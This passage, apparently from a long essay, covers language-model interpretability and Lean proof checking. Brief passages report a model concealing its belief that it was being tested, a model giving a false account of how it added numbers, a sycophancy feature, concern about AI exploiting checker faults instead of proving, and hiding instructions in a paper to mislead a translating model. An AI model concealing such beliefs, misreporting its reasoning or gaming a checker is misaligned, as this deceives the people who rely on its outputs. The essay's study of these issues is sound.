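Such a diagram describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it with experiments on the original model. For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Turing's clerk could not have said what would have changed the answer "Canberra", even with a complete record of the arithmetic behind it. The researchers found one such change for "Austin" by identifying an intermediate step and replacing it.

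The researchers say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

The model does not add two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two processes running side by side:

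- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The answer should be near 92 and end in 5, so the model prints 95.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no obvious sum, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the model had to add 36 to 1959 to predict that the volume came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit as its label suggests, even when nobody has asked for a sum.

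When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers also traced how the model got the answer in that conversation, and found the same two processes. They think its explanation differs from its method because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the automatic adjustment of its weights.

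The model's account justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it and confirm that 36 + 59 is 95, but it does not explain why the model printed 95. Someone who relied on the account might also expect the wrong kind of mistake. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, whereas a bad estimate of the sum's size could give 105 just as easily as 85.

Zerilli thought people should explain a machine's decisions by giving reasons, much as they explain their own. Here the reasons sounded right, and only inspection showed that they were false.

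### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since the model produces one word or part of a word at a time, it might have written most of this line before anything inside it favoured a particular rhyme. The researchers expected something like that, but found the following:

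1. At the end of the first line, features for words that rhyme with "it" become active.
2. These activate features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, before the model has printed any of the second line.
3. The "rabbit" features make the model more likely to print "like", which leads into a comparison with a rabbit.
4. They then make it more likely to print "rabbit" at the end.

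When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model chose words that led towards "habit" instead. They could also make it end the line with "green" by activating a feature from another poem, but this worked only at the line break. When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

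The researchers found features for an upcoming rhyme in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always choose an ending in advance, or the substitute model they used to study it may lack some of the features involved.

### Whether another explanation would fit as well

The experiment also fits another explanation, that the "rabbit" features mark a topic instead of an ending. Activating them would then make the model write about rabbits, and the word would tend to appear somewhere. One of Lindsey and colleagues' examples of success ends in "a timid hare", which fits a topic better than a chosen last word. But "habit" was the other candidate for the original couplet, and it has nothing in common with "rabbit" except its sound. Overall, the evidence favours an ending, though the model probably doesn't represent it entirely separately from its meaning.

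Networks that do the same task can also use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a study by Zhong and colleagues of networks trained on the clock-face addition task. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong's team called the "clock" algorithm. Others used a different one, which they called "pizza", and a single network could run several algorithms in parallel. So an explanation that is correct for one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers, and finding one algorithm in a network does not rule out others.

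*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several common interpretability methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper compares the field with brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many spots that a few were bound to match by chance.

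They recommend treating an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the available evidence could single out one explanation. If two explanations predict the same result for every possible experiment, more data won't help choose between them. The addition and rhyme findings are better supported than the dead salmon result, because changing a feature had specific effects on what the model printed. But a successful prediction about one feature does not confirm the whole diagram.

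Researchers also disagree about which parts of a network to study. They usually build a substitute for the neurons because networks seem to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, argues that this was largely a misreading of early evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts developed from a single theme. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

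If Cammarata is right, researchers could study the original network and would no longer have to check whether a substitute matches it. But they would still have to find out how the neurons work together. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one aim of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. A neuron that has one job in ordinary text might do something else in an unusual conversation, which may be where the harmful behaviour appears.

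### From diagrams to sentences

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms, by breaking the network into parts and working out how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar, earlier move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

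Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Lindsey says the work is urgent partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that filters out noisy readings and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

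In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a list of the model's internal numbers in a passage of text, and a second copy to recover the numbers from that description alone. The more accurately the second copy recovers the numbers, the more information about them the description must contain.

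A description can pass this test and still be false. If the first copy always wrote "cat" for dogs and the second always read it that way, they would recover the numbers perfectly. Such a swap may be unlikely because both copies start with an ordinary command of language, but the training does not specifically reward accuracy or even readability. The researchers therefore checked their most important findings in other ways, for instance by varying the prompts.

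They used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and reported cases where it "believed, but did not say" that someone was testing it. So mental vocabulary reappears in the results of inspection. But the tool's wording is poor evidence that this vocabulary is appropriate, because the tool began as a copy of a model trained on human writing, and people often mention beliefs when they write about behaviour. Lindsey puts the word "thinking" in quotation marks when describing investigations of harmful behaviour by AI systems.

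### A feature for flattery

In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they labelled "sycophancy", meaning flattery or agreement intended to please. It was one of 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a feature which is active when a model flatters someone need not be a concept of flattery, since people can be sycophantic without having the concept. The feature may instead correspond to a character trait or, more cautiously, to a tendency to behave that way.

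Sycophancy resembles the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early. If Chalmers is right about sycophancy, inspection has found an internal sign of the habit, which nobody had found in the chess program. But it hasn't shown that the model has the goal of flattering people. For that, researchers would need evidence that the model adapts its behaviour to the goal, for example by switching from compliments to something else when a user dislikes them.

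### What the word "plans" adds

Lindsey and colleagues say that Claude plans its rhymes, but one can report the same findings without the word "plans". Features for "rabbit" became active at the line break and made the model more likely to print first "like" and then "rabbit". This already explains why the model printed "like".

Such a report still relies on meaning, because the researchers identified the "rabbit" features by what they represent, not by their weights. Without those labels, the explanation would be as unintelligible as the clerk's record. So far, inspecting language models has mostly replaced talk of beliefs and intentions with talk of what internal states represent. The explanation is entirely mathematical only for the small arithmetic networks, and even there a reader has to know which numbers the angles stand for.

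McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to programs help show what the word "plans" adds. Another model might prepare its rhymes using quite different features, and "plans" would describe what the two models have in common. The word also gives us reason to expect certain behavior. If someone blocks one ending, another suitable ending should replace it, and the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" confirms this. If an awkward word turns up in the middle of the line, the words after it should work around it. The experiments did not directly show this, and testing it would mean forcing an awkward word into the line and letting the model continue.

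But the word "plans" may also lead us to expect too much. When the researchers activated "green" after a line ending in "gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet trying to write a rhyming couplet would probably reject "green" if it came to mind, but the model kept it and adapted the line to suit it. This is not conclusive, because the researchers may have activated the feature too strongly for anything else in the model to override it. For now, "plans" is a good word for how the ending shapes the line, but there is less evidence that the model checks the ending against a further aim, such as rhyming.

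### Goals and predictions

Chalmers wants researchers to identify not only concepts but also *propositional attitudes*, such as belief or desire towards a statement. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model does not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers found a complete statement, the model could be aiming at it, expecting it or merely supposing it. He proposes a "thought log" that would record such attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment that moving the queen will probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

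He uses two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what an internal state represents. According to the first, a state represents whatever it reliably carries information about. According to the second, what it represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Neither seems to be enough alone, because the first works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open.

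For the couplet, the second principle suggests an entry such as "Goal: the line ends in 'rabbit'", because the features lead the model to write a line with that ending. The first principle suggests "Prediction: the line ends in 'rabbit'", because the features are a good sign of how the line will end. The experiments fit both entries. Training a language model to predict text favors representing a likely ending early, because a line that will end in "rabbit" is more likely to contain "like a". When the model writes the text itself, the prediction also helps cause that ending.

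The same forced-word experiment could help to distinguish a goal from a prediction. If somebody inserted a phrase that made "rabbit" unlikely, a prediction should fade, while a goal should cause the model to steer back towards "rabbit". Real models may do some of each, and the words "goal" and "prediction" may not fit well. Chalmers allows for this, and expects researchers to develop new categories of attitude for AI systems.

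He also answers the claim that nobody needs attitudes to explain an AI system, which is close to the fourth step of the argument. He grants that an algorithmic explanation may be possible in principle and will often predict better, but he thinks it may be too hard for people to understand, may miss generalisations, and would not show *why* the system acted. The first two objections seem right for large models. The third is doubtful for the rhyme, because the features explain why the model printed "like" whether or not anyone calls them a goal.

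Chalmers's proposal does not depend on whether models have minds, because it uses "goal" in a broad sense in which he would say even a thermostat has the goal of a 70-degree room. The model may well have the goal of ending the line with "rabbit" in that sense, whether or not it wants anything the way a person does. He treats that question as a separate project, to which interpretability might also contribute.

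### When a language model has a belief

Some experiments seem to change what a model believes. Chalmers describes one in which researchers adjusted part of GPT-J, an earlier language model, so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally give the same travel advice and also complete the sentence with the Eiffel Tower.

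Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set out conditions for saying that an internal state represents a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) they propose four:

- *Accuracy*: it mostly matches the truth on matters where the model should know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs it represents fit together logically and in their probabilities.
- *Uniformity*: it represents beliefs in the same way across different subjects.
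- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing outputs.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Many internal patterns may be roughly coherent without the model using them. They also treat coherence and uniformity as matters of degree, which fits cases like the Eiffel Tower one, where the model used the changed state when giving travel advice but failed to draw an obvious connection.

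The "rabbit" features clearly meet the condition of use. The other conditions are harder to apply, because it is unclear which statement the features represent. If they represent "this line will end in 'rabbit'", then the "habit" features, which are active at the same time, should represent "this line will end in 'habit'", and both statements can't be true. Treating the features as probabilities would remove the contradiction, but nobody has shown that they behave that way, for instance that the value for one ending falls as another becomes more likely. Uniformity is also in doubt, since the researchers found such features in only half of the poems. By this standard, the couplet is evidence of a state that guides what the model writes, but not yet of a belief.

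The model might still believe that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", since it produced the rhyme. However, as in Cummins's chess program example, a connection that activates "rabbit" after certain sounds might work more like an instruction the machine carries out than like a statement it could use as a premise in other reasoning. Researchers could test this by changing the connection and then asking the model which words rhyme. If its answers did not change, the model would have separate mechanisms for making rhymes and for talking about them, as it does for addition.

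These conditions assume that a belief is something inside the model, whereas Dennett's intentional stance depends only on behaviour. On his view, the couplet experiment could show how the model behaves as if it had planned a rhyme. But if the behaviour stayed the same, finding no "rabbit" features would not count against saying that the model had planned it.

Sceptics can accept all of the experiments too. Chalmers cites the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued in 2022 that people should not describe the language models of the time as having beliefs or knowledge, because a model by itself only generates likely continuations of text and cannot check what it says against the world. The couplet shows that generating a likely continuation is not always a simple process, since it can involve preparing for words that come much later, but this preparation does not include any check against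 the world.

The edited belief about the Eiffel Tower is a better test of Shanahan's objection than the rhyme, because whether two words rhyme depends on language rather than on facts about rabbits. The altered model could not look at Paris to discover its mistake. A model that can search the web or use a camera might discover it, and researchers could then see whether the evidence changes only its next answer or also the internal state behind its other answers about the tower.

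## Checking the proof instead of the program that wrote it (2005–2026)

When a language model writes a mathematical proof, readers don't need to know whether the model believes it. They can check the proof themselves, as they did with the short calculation that refuted the Jacobian conjecture. If a proof is too long to read, a second program can check it. This checker can be far simpler than the model, and it is the only program readers then need to understand or trust.

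### How Lean checks a short proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one whose every step somebody has checked against the basic rules of logic and the foundations of mathematics. Computers usually do the checking, because there are so many steps. Mathematicians' favourite system for this is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A". With the names changed and the layout simplified, it reads:

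```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem. `Prop` means that A and B can be any statements, and ∧ means "and". The other lines tell Lean how to build a proof:

| Line | What it does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| `intro h` | Assumes "A and B" and names the assumption *h* | "B and A" |
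| `apply And.intro` | Splits the goal into two | B, then A |
| `exact h.right` | Proves B from the second half of *h* | A |
| `exact h.left` | Proves A from the first half of *h* | Nothing |

Lean turns these instructions into one expression, `fun h => And.intro h.right h.left`, and passes it to a small core program called the kernel. By the Curry-Howard correspondence, this expression is also the program that swaps the two items in a pair, and the kernel checks it as a type checker would. Its type is "A and B implies B and A", which is the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

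Someone could instead replace the last four lines with the single word `grind`, which makes Lean search for a proof automatically. The search can use any method, because the kernel still has to accept the resulting expression. The kernel applies the same check to Lean code written by a language model or a stranger on the internet. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this checking eases a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result. People who have never met can contribute parts of the same proof. Hales reports that more than 700 people have contributed to Lean's main library, Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

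### The four-colour theorem and code that carries its own proof

In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof had to trust the programs that tested whether each configuration was reducible. Gonthier wrote such a program in Coq and proved that any configuration it approves is reducible. Coq checked that proof and then ran the program on the 633 configurations from the 1996 version. Readers don't have to read Gonthier's program or write another to compare with it, but they do have to trust Coq's kernel. Many people use that kernel for unrelated work, so a fault in it is more likely to be noticed.

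De Millo and colleagues had argued in 1979 that proofs about programs would convince few people because nobody would want to read them. Gonthier's proof did not depend on people reading it. But it did not answer the other complaint about the theorem, that a list of 633 cases, even perfectly checked, doesn't explain why four colours are enough.

George Necula and Peter Lee had proposed a similar division of labour for software in 1996, called proof-carrying code. Someone who wants to run a stranger's program first publishes a safety rule, for instance that the program may read only items 0 to 9 of a list. The stranger sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient's computer works out from the program's text what must be true for it to obey the rule, then checks that the proof establishes this.

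Suppose the program contains the instruction "if *i* is less than 10, read item *i*", where *i* is never negative. The recipient's computer derives the condition "if *i* is less than 10, then *i* is less than 10", which is trivial to prove. If somebody changes the program's 10 to 100 on the way, the condition becomes "if *i* is less than 100, then *i* is less than 10". This is false, so it can't be proved, and the recipient's computer refuses to run the program. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether they meant well. The program might still be useless, because the rule covers only what the program may read.

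### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, with help from AI. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition, and that the disproof relied on this gap. The same gap allowed a proof of "False", from which every statement follows, so it could equally have been used to "prove" the conjecture. Lean's developers produced a fix one hour after someone reported the underlying fault.

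The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda lacked the kernel's fault but had another, and the file exploited both. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson thought this supported his doubts about such checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam had used an AI system to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one he found. These mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than an attempt to prove a theorem, but they show that a second checker can help.

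In October, de Moura (2026) announced a stronger safeguard in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under the close supervision of Lean developer Joachim Breitner, Claude had written a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker can never accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof, which is a little circular, but this would put con-leche at risk only if the kernel had wrongly accepted this particular proof.

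Con-leche could also fail because of a fault in the compiler that translates it for the machine. Lean therefore includes a second version, written in another language, that is unlikely to have the same fault. Chips can also have faults. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, recall that the mathematician Thomas Nicely found a fault in early Pentium processors when his code for generating primes went wrong. Anyone worried about this can rerun the check on a different kind of machine.

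The Collatz episode shows that, as long as a kernel may contain faults, the chance that an accepted proof is wrong depends somewhat on who or what wrote it, and why. De Moura says that ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because another part of Lean would have caught the bad definition. Someone had to bypass that part and send the definition directly to the kernel. An author looking for a way to cheat might do this, but an honest author would almost never do it by mistake. An author who picks convenient numbers for a Miller–Rabin test poses a similar but much more serious problem.

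Some people worried in 2026 that AI systems might exploit such faults instead of finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen one do so unless asked to. With a fully verified checker, there would be even less reason to ask about the motives of a proof's author.

### What exactly Lean has checked

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it does. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Lean version states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and both sides are 0 when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though it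 would reject any proof of it.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this mistake. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the proof would still succeed. Experts can usually spot either kind in a couple of lines, but this is much harder when the statement depends on concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement, in an AI-written library, and reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. According to Xena Project, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a careless mistake in such a long list would probably make the theorem false, but it is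 a judgment about likelihood and not part of the proof.

Readers can also have Lean list the axioms a proof relies on. If an author had assumed the theorem as an extra axiom, that axiom would appear in the list. An unexpected entry can be harmless, though. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line proof about even numbers whose list grew from two axioms to three in a new release of Lean, although the proof's text had not changed. The added axiom was the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept.

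### Duede and Davey's two claims

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, argue that if an opaque AI system outputs only that a theorem is true, people have at best inductive grounds for believing it, based on the system's past success. But if the system stores a proof and a transparent checker verifies it, they argue, people can know the theorem a priori, even if nobody could ever read the proof.

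To support the first claim, they imagine a network that has learned from examples to say whether four colours are enough for a given map. It has never been wrong in tests, and it now reports that four colours are enough for every map on an important list. They think people would then have good reason to believe the result but would not have mathematical knowledge of it, because nobody can say what reasoning, if any, the network carried out. They compare the network to Burge's example of a genius with an excellent record whose explanations nobody can follow. De Moura makes a similar point more bluntly in a talk about Lean, saying that "an AI said so" is not mathematics without the verifier.

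A transparent checker differs because people know what it is doing at each stage. In Duede and Davey's example, someone could truthfully say that the program is now on inference 15,435 and is testing whether the step follows from "P" and "if P, then Q". The program does what a person would do, but faster and without getting tired. Duede and Davey conclude that it extends people's own reasoning, much as memory does.

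Here Duede and Davey rely on the view that Burge held in 1998, before he changed his mind about testimony. They could reply that they compare a checker to memory, not to a speaker, and that Burge did not retract his view about memory. They also treat eyesight as part of reasoning when people use it to read their own notes. But a mathematician's notes set out reasoning that the mathematician once followed, whereas a screen that shows only "no errors" sets out none. Its reader depends on the fact that this machine produced the message, as does the reader of the printout "65,537 is prime".

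Their account also lets people trust a transparent process without evidence that it is reliable, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Anyone who has read about the Collatz disproof has a reason to doubt Lean's kernel. They would answer that doubt by pointing to the repair, the other checkers that agree, and the proof about con-leche. Most of that evidence is empirical, so for well-informed readers, knowledge that depends on a checked proof is probably not purely a priori.

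Even so, the difference between the two claims matters, whatever we call the knowledge. People who have only a model's answer must judge whether the problem resembles those the model solved before, and if the model is opaque, they may not know which resemblances matter. A checked proof makes that judgment unnecessary. They may still doubt the formal statement or the fairly small program that checked the proof, but other people can examine both too.

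### The objection from translation

Tanswell and Berg deny that checking can give people proper mathematical justification for what language models produce. They start from the problem that any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. A model trained on sums might have learned a rule that agrees with addition except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it gives 5 for 2 + 2. People who learn to add share a biology and a culture, and they rarely disagree about how to apply the rule to new sums. Tanswell and Berg see no such assurance with models, so a model's good record can only make its next answer probably correct.

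If the model writes in Lean, the kernel will reject 2 + 2 = 5, whatever concept led the model to write it. Tanswell and Berg are therefore mainly concerned with the earlier step, in which a model translates an ordinary written proof into Lean. If Lean rejects the result, the translation may have introduced an error into a correct proof. If Lean accepts it, the model may have made the theorem trivial or added an assumption. Someone could even hide an instruction in a paper for the model to translate an easier theorem.

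A person could check the translation, but Tanswell and Berg think people would do this badly. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person watches for errors. Staying alert for errors gets harder as they become rarer.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) supports part of this objection. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing, and the paper shows that doing this in general is harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result doesn't rule out success in particular cases. But the paper also gives examples of mismatches, including OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

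They distinguish translating an entire text faithfully from finding any Lean proof of a theorem that somebody has already stated correctly in Lean. This distinction helps show how far the objection goes. In the second task, it doesn't matter whether the Lean proof resembles the written one. If it differs, readers have one checked proof and one unchecked proof of the same theorem.

So Tanswell and Berg are right that Lean accepting a translation does not show that the original paper is correct. Their objection is much weaker against someone who concludes only that the formal statement is true. That person still has to understand the statement, but it is often far shorter than the proof. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely linked to the prime numbers. Breitner reports that the proof was in Lean and that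 people quickly checked it with con-leche. Its statement could be compared with the one already in Mathlib, which is a few lines long. For the finite simple groups, readers have to check thousands of lines of definitions, and staying alert becomes difficult again.

Tanswell and Berg would still call this justification probabilistic, because it depends on errors being unlikely. It does, but so does the justification for the four-colour theorem and for any long proof checked by hand.

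### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had been through a proof checker. Xena Project reports that around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and that these three did not.

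A sign error is a good example of what a checker catches. A tired reader may miss that *a* − (*b* − *c*) has been rewritten as *a* − *b* − *c*, but Lean won't accept the two as equal without a proof, and in general none exists. The withdrawals therefore somewhat support the case for checking, though three papers are too few to compare error rates.

A paper can include Lean code without Lean having checked its main result. Xena Project counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically tested the rest of the code, though Xena Project had no reason to expect failures.

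The same question arose in December, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI claims that a space can have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure from the standard one. A single such space would disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a build report according to which Lean accepted a proof of one example. The papers contain broader claims, including that infinitely many exist.

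Running the checker can be difficult. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI produced in 11 days, has 13 million lines. The mathematician behind the Xena Project ran out of memory trying to compile it, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Readers without such a machine have to trust someone else's report that the proof compiles in Lean.

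### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The same method now works for ordinary software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

Programmers often test a library by "fuzzing", or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's system turned existing fuzzing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Fuzzing could never try all the inputs of that size, because their number has more than 150 million digits. Rocq checks the proofs, which come to about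 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V, a family of processors. They are stronger than proofs about source code because they hold even if the compiler is faulty. But compiling the same library for a laptop with a different processor produces a different program, which the proofs don't cover. The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that the tests use.

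Most importantly, a library could pass as free of crashes and still give wrong answers, for example by always turning 3 April into 4 March. Claude proved more for one piece of software. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux operating system's code for zlib, a compression method, conforms to a published standard. That was possible because people had already written down how zlib should behave.

For most software, nobody has written a detailed enough specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They describe how an Anthropic engineer asked Claude to formalise a piece of the company's own software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the software is correct, because the proofs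 apply only to Claude's own description of it.

### What a checked proof leaves unexplained

A checked proof may not even explain why its theorem is true. Quanta Magazine describes another of Alpöge's results, which showed that an object ruled out by an influential 1996 paper does exist. After a formal proof of one version, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid said people were becoming confident that the statement was correct, but that the effort to digest the argument had "just begun".

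Checking a proof reveals little about the system that produced it. The invalid Collatz disproof passed only because of unrelated faults in two checkers, and somebody had reported the one in nanoda shortly before. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. The finished file would be the same either way, so finding out would require examining the model's training data, its record of the work or the network itself. Even when a proof is correct, Lean's approval doesn't show why the model tried one approach before another, or how many it abandoned.

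For that reason, a long list of checked proofs is also poor evidence about a model's other work. A model that wrote a thousand bad proofs for every good one could produce the same list, because the checker would have removed the failures. If someone asks the model whether to accept a job offer, or asks it to summarize a political dispute fairly, there is no formal statement to prove and no checker to remove the bad answers.
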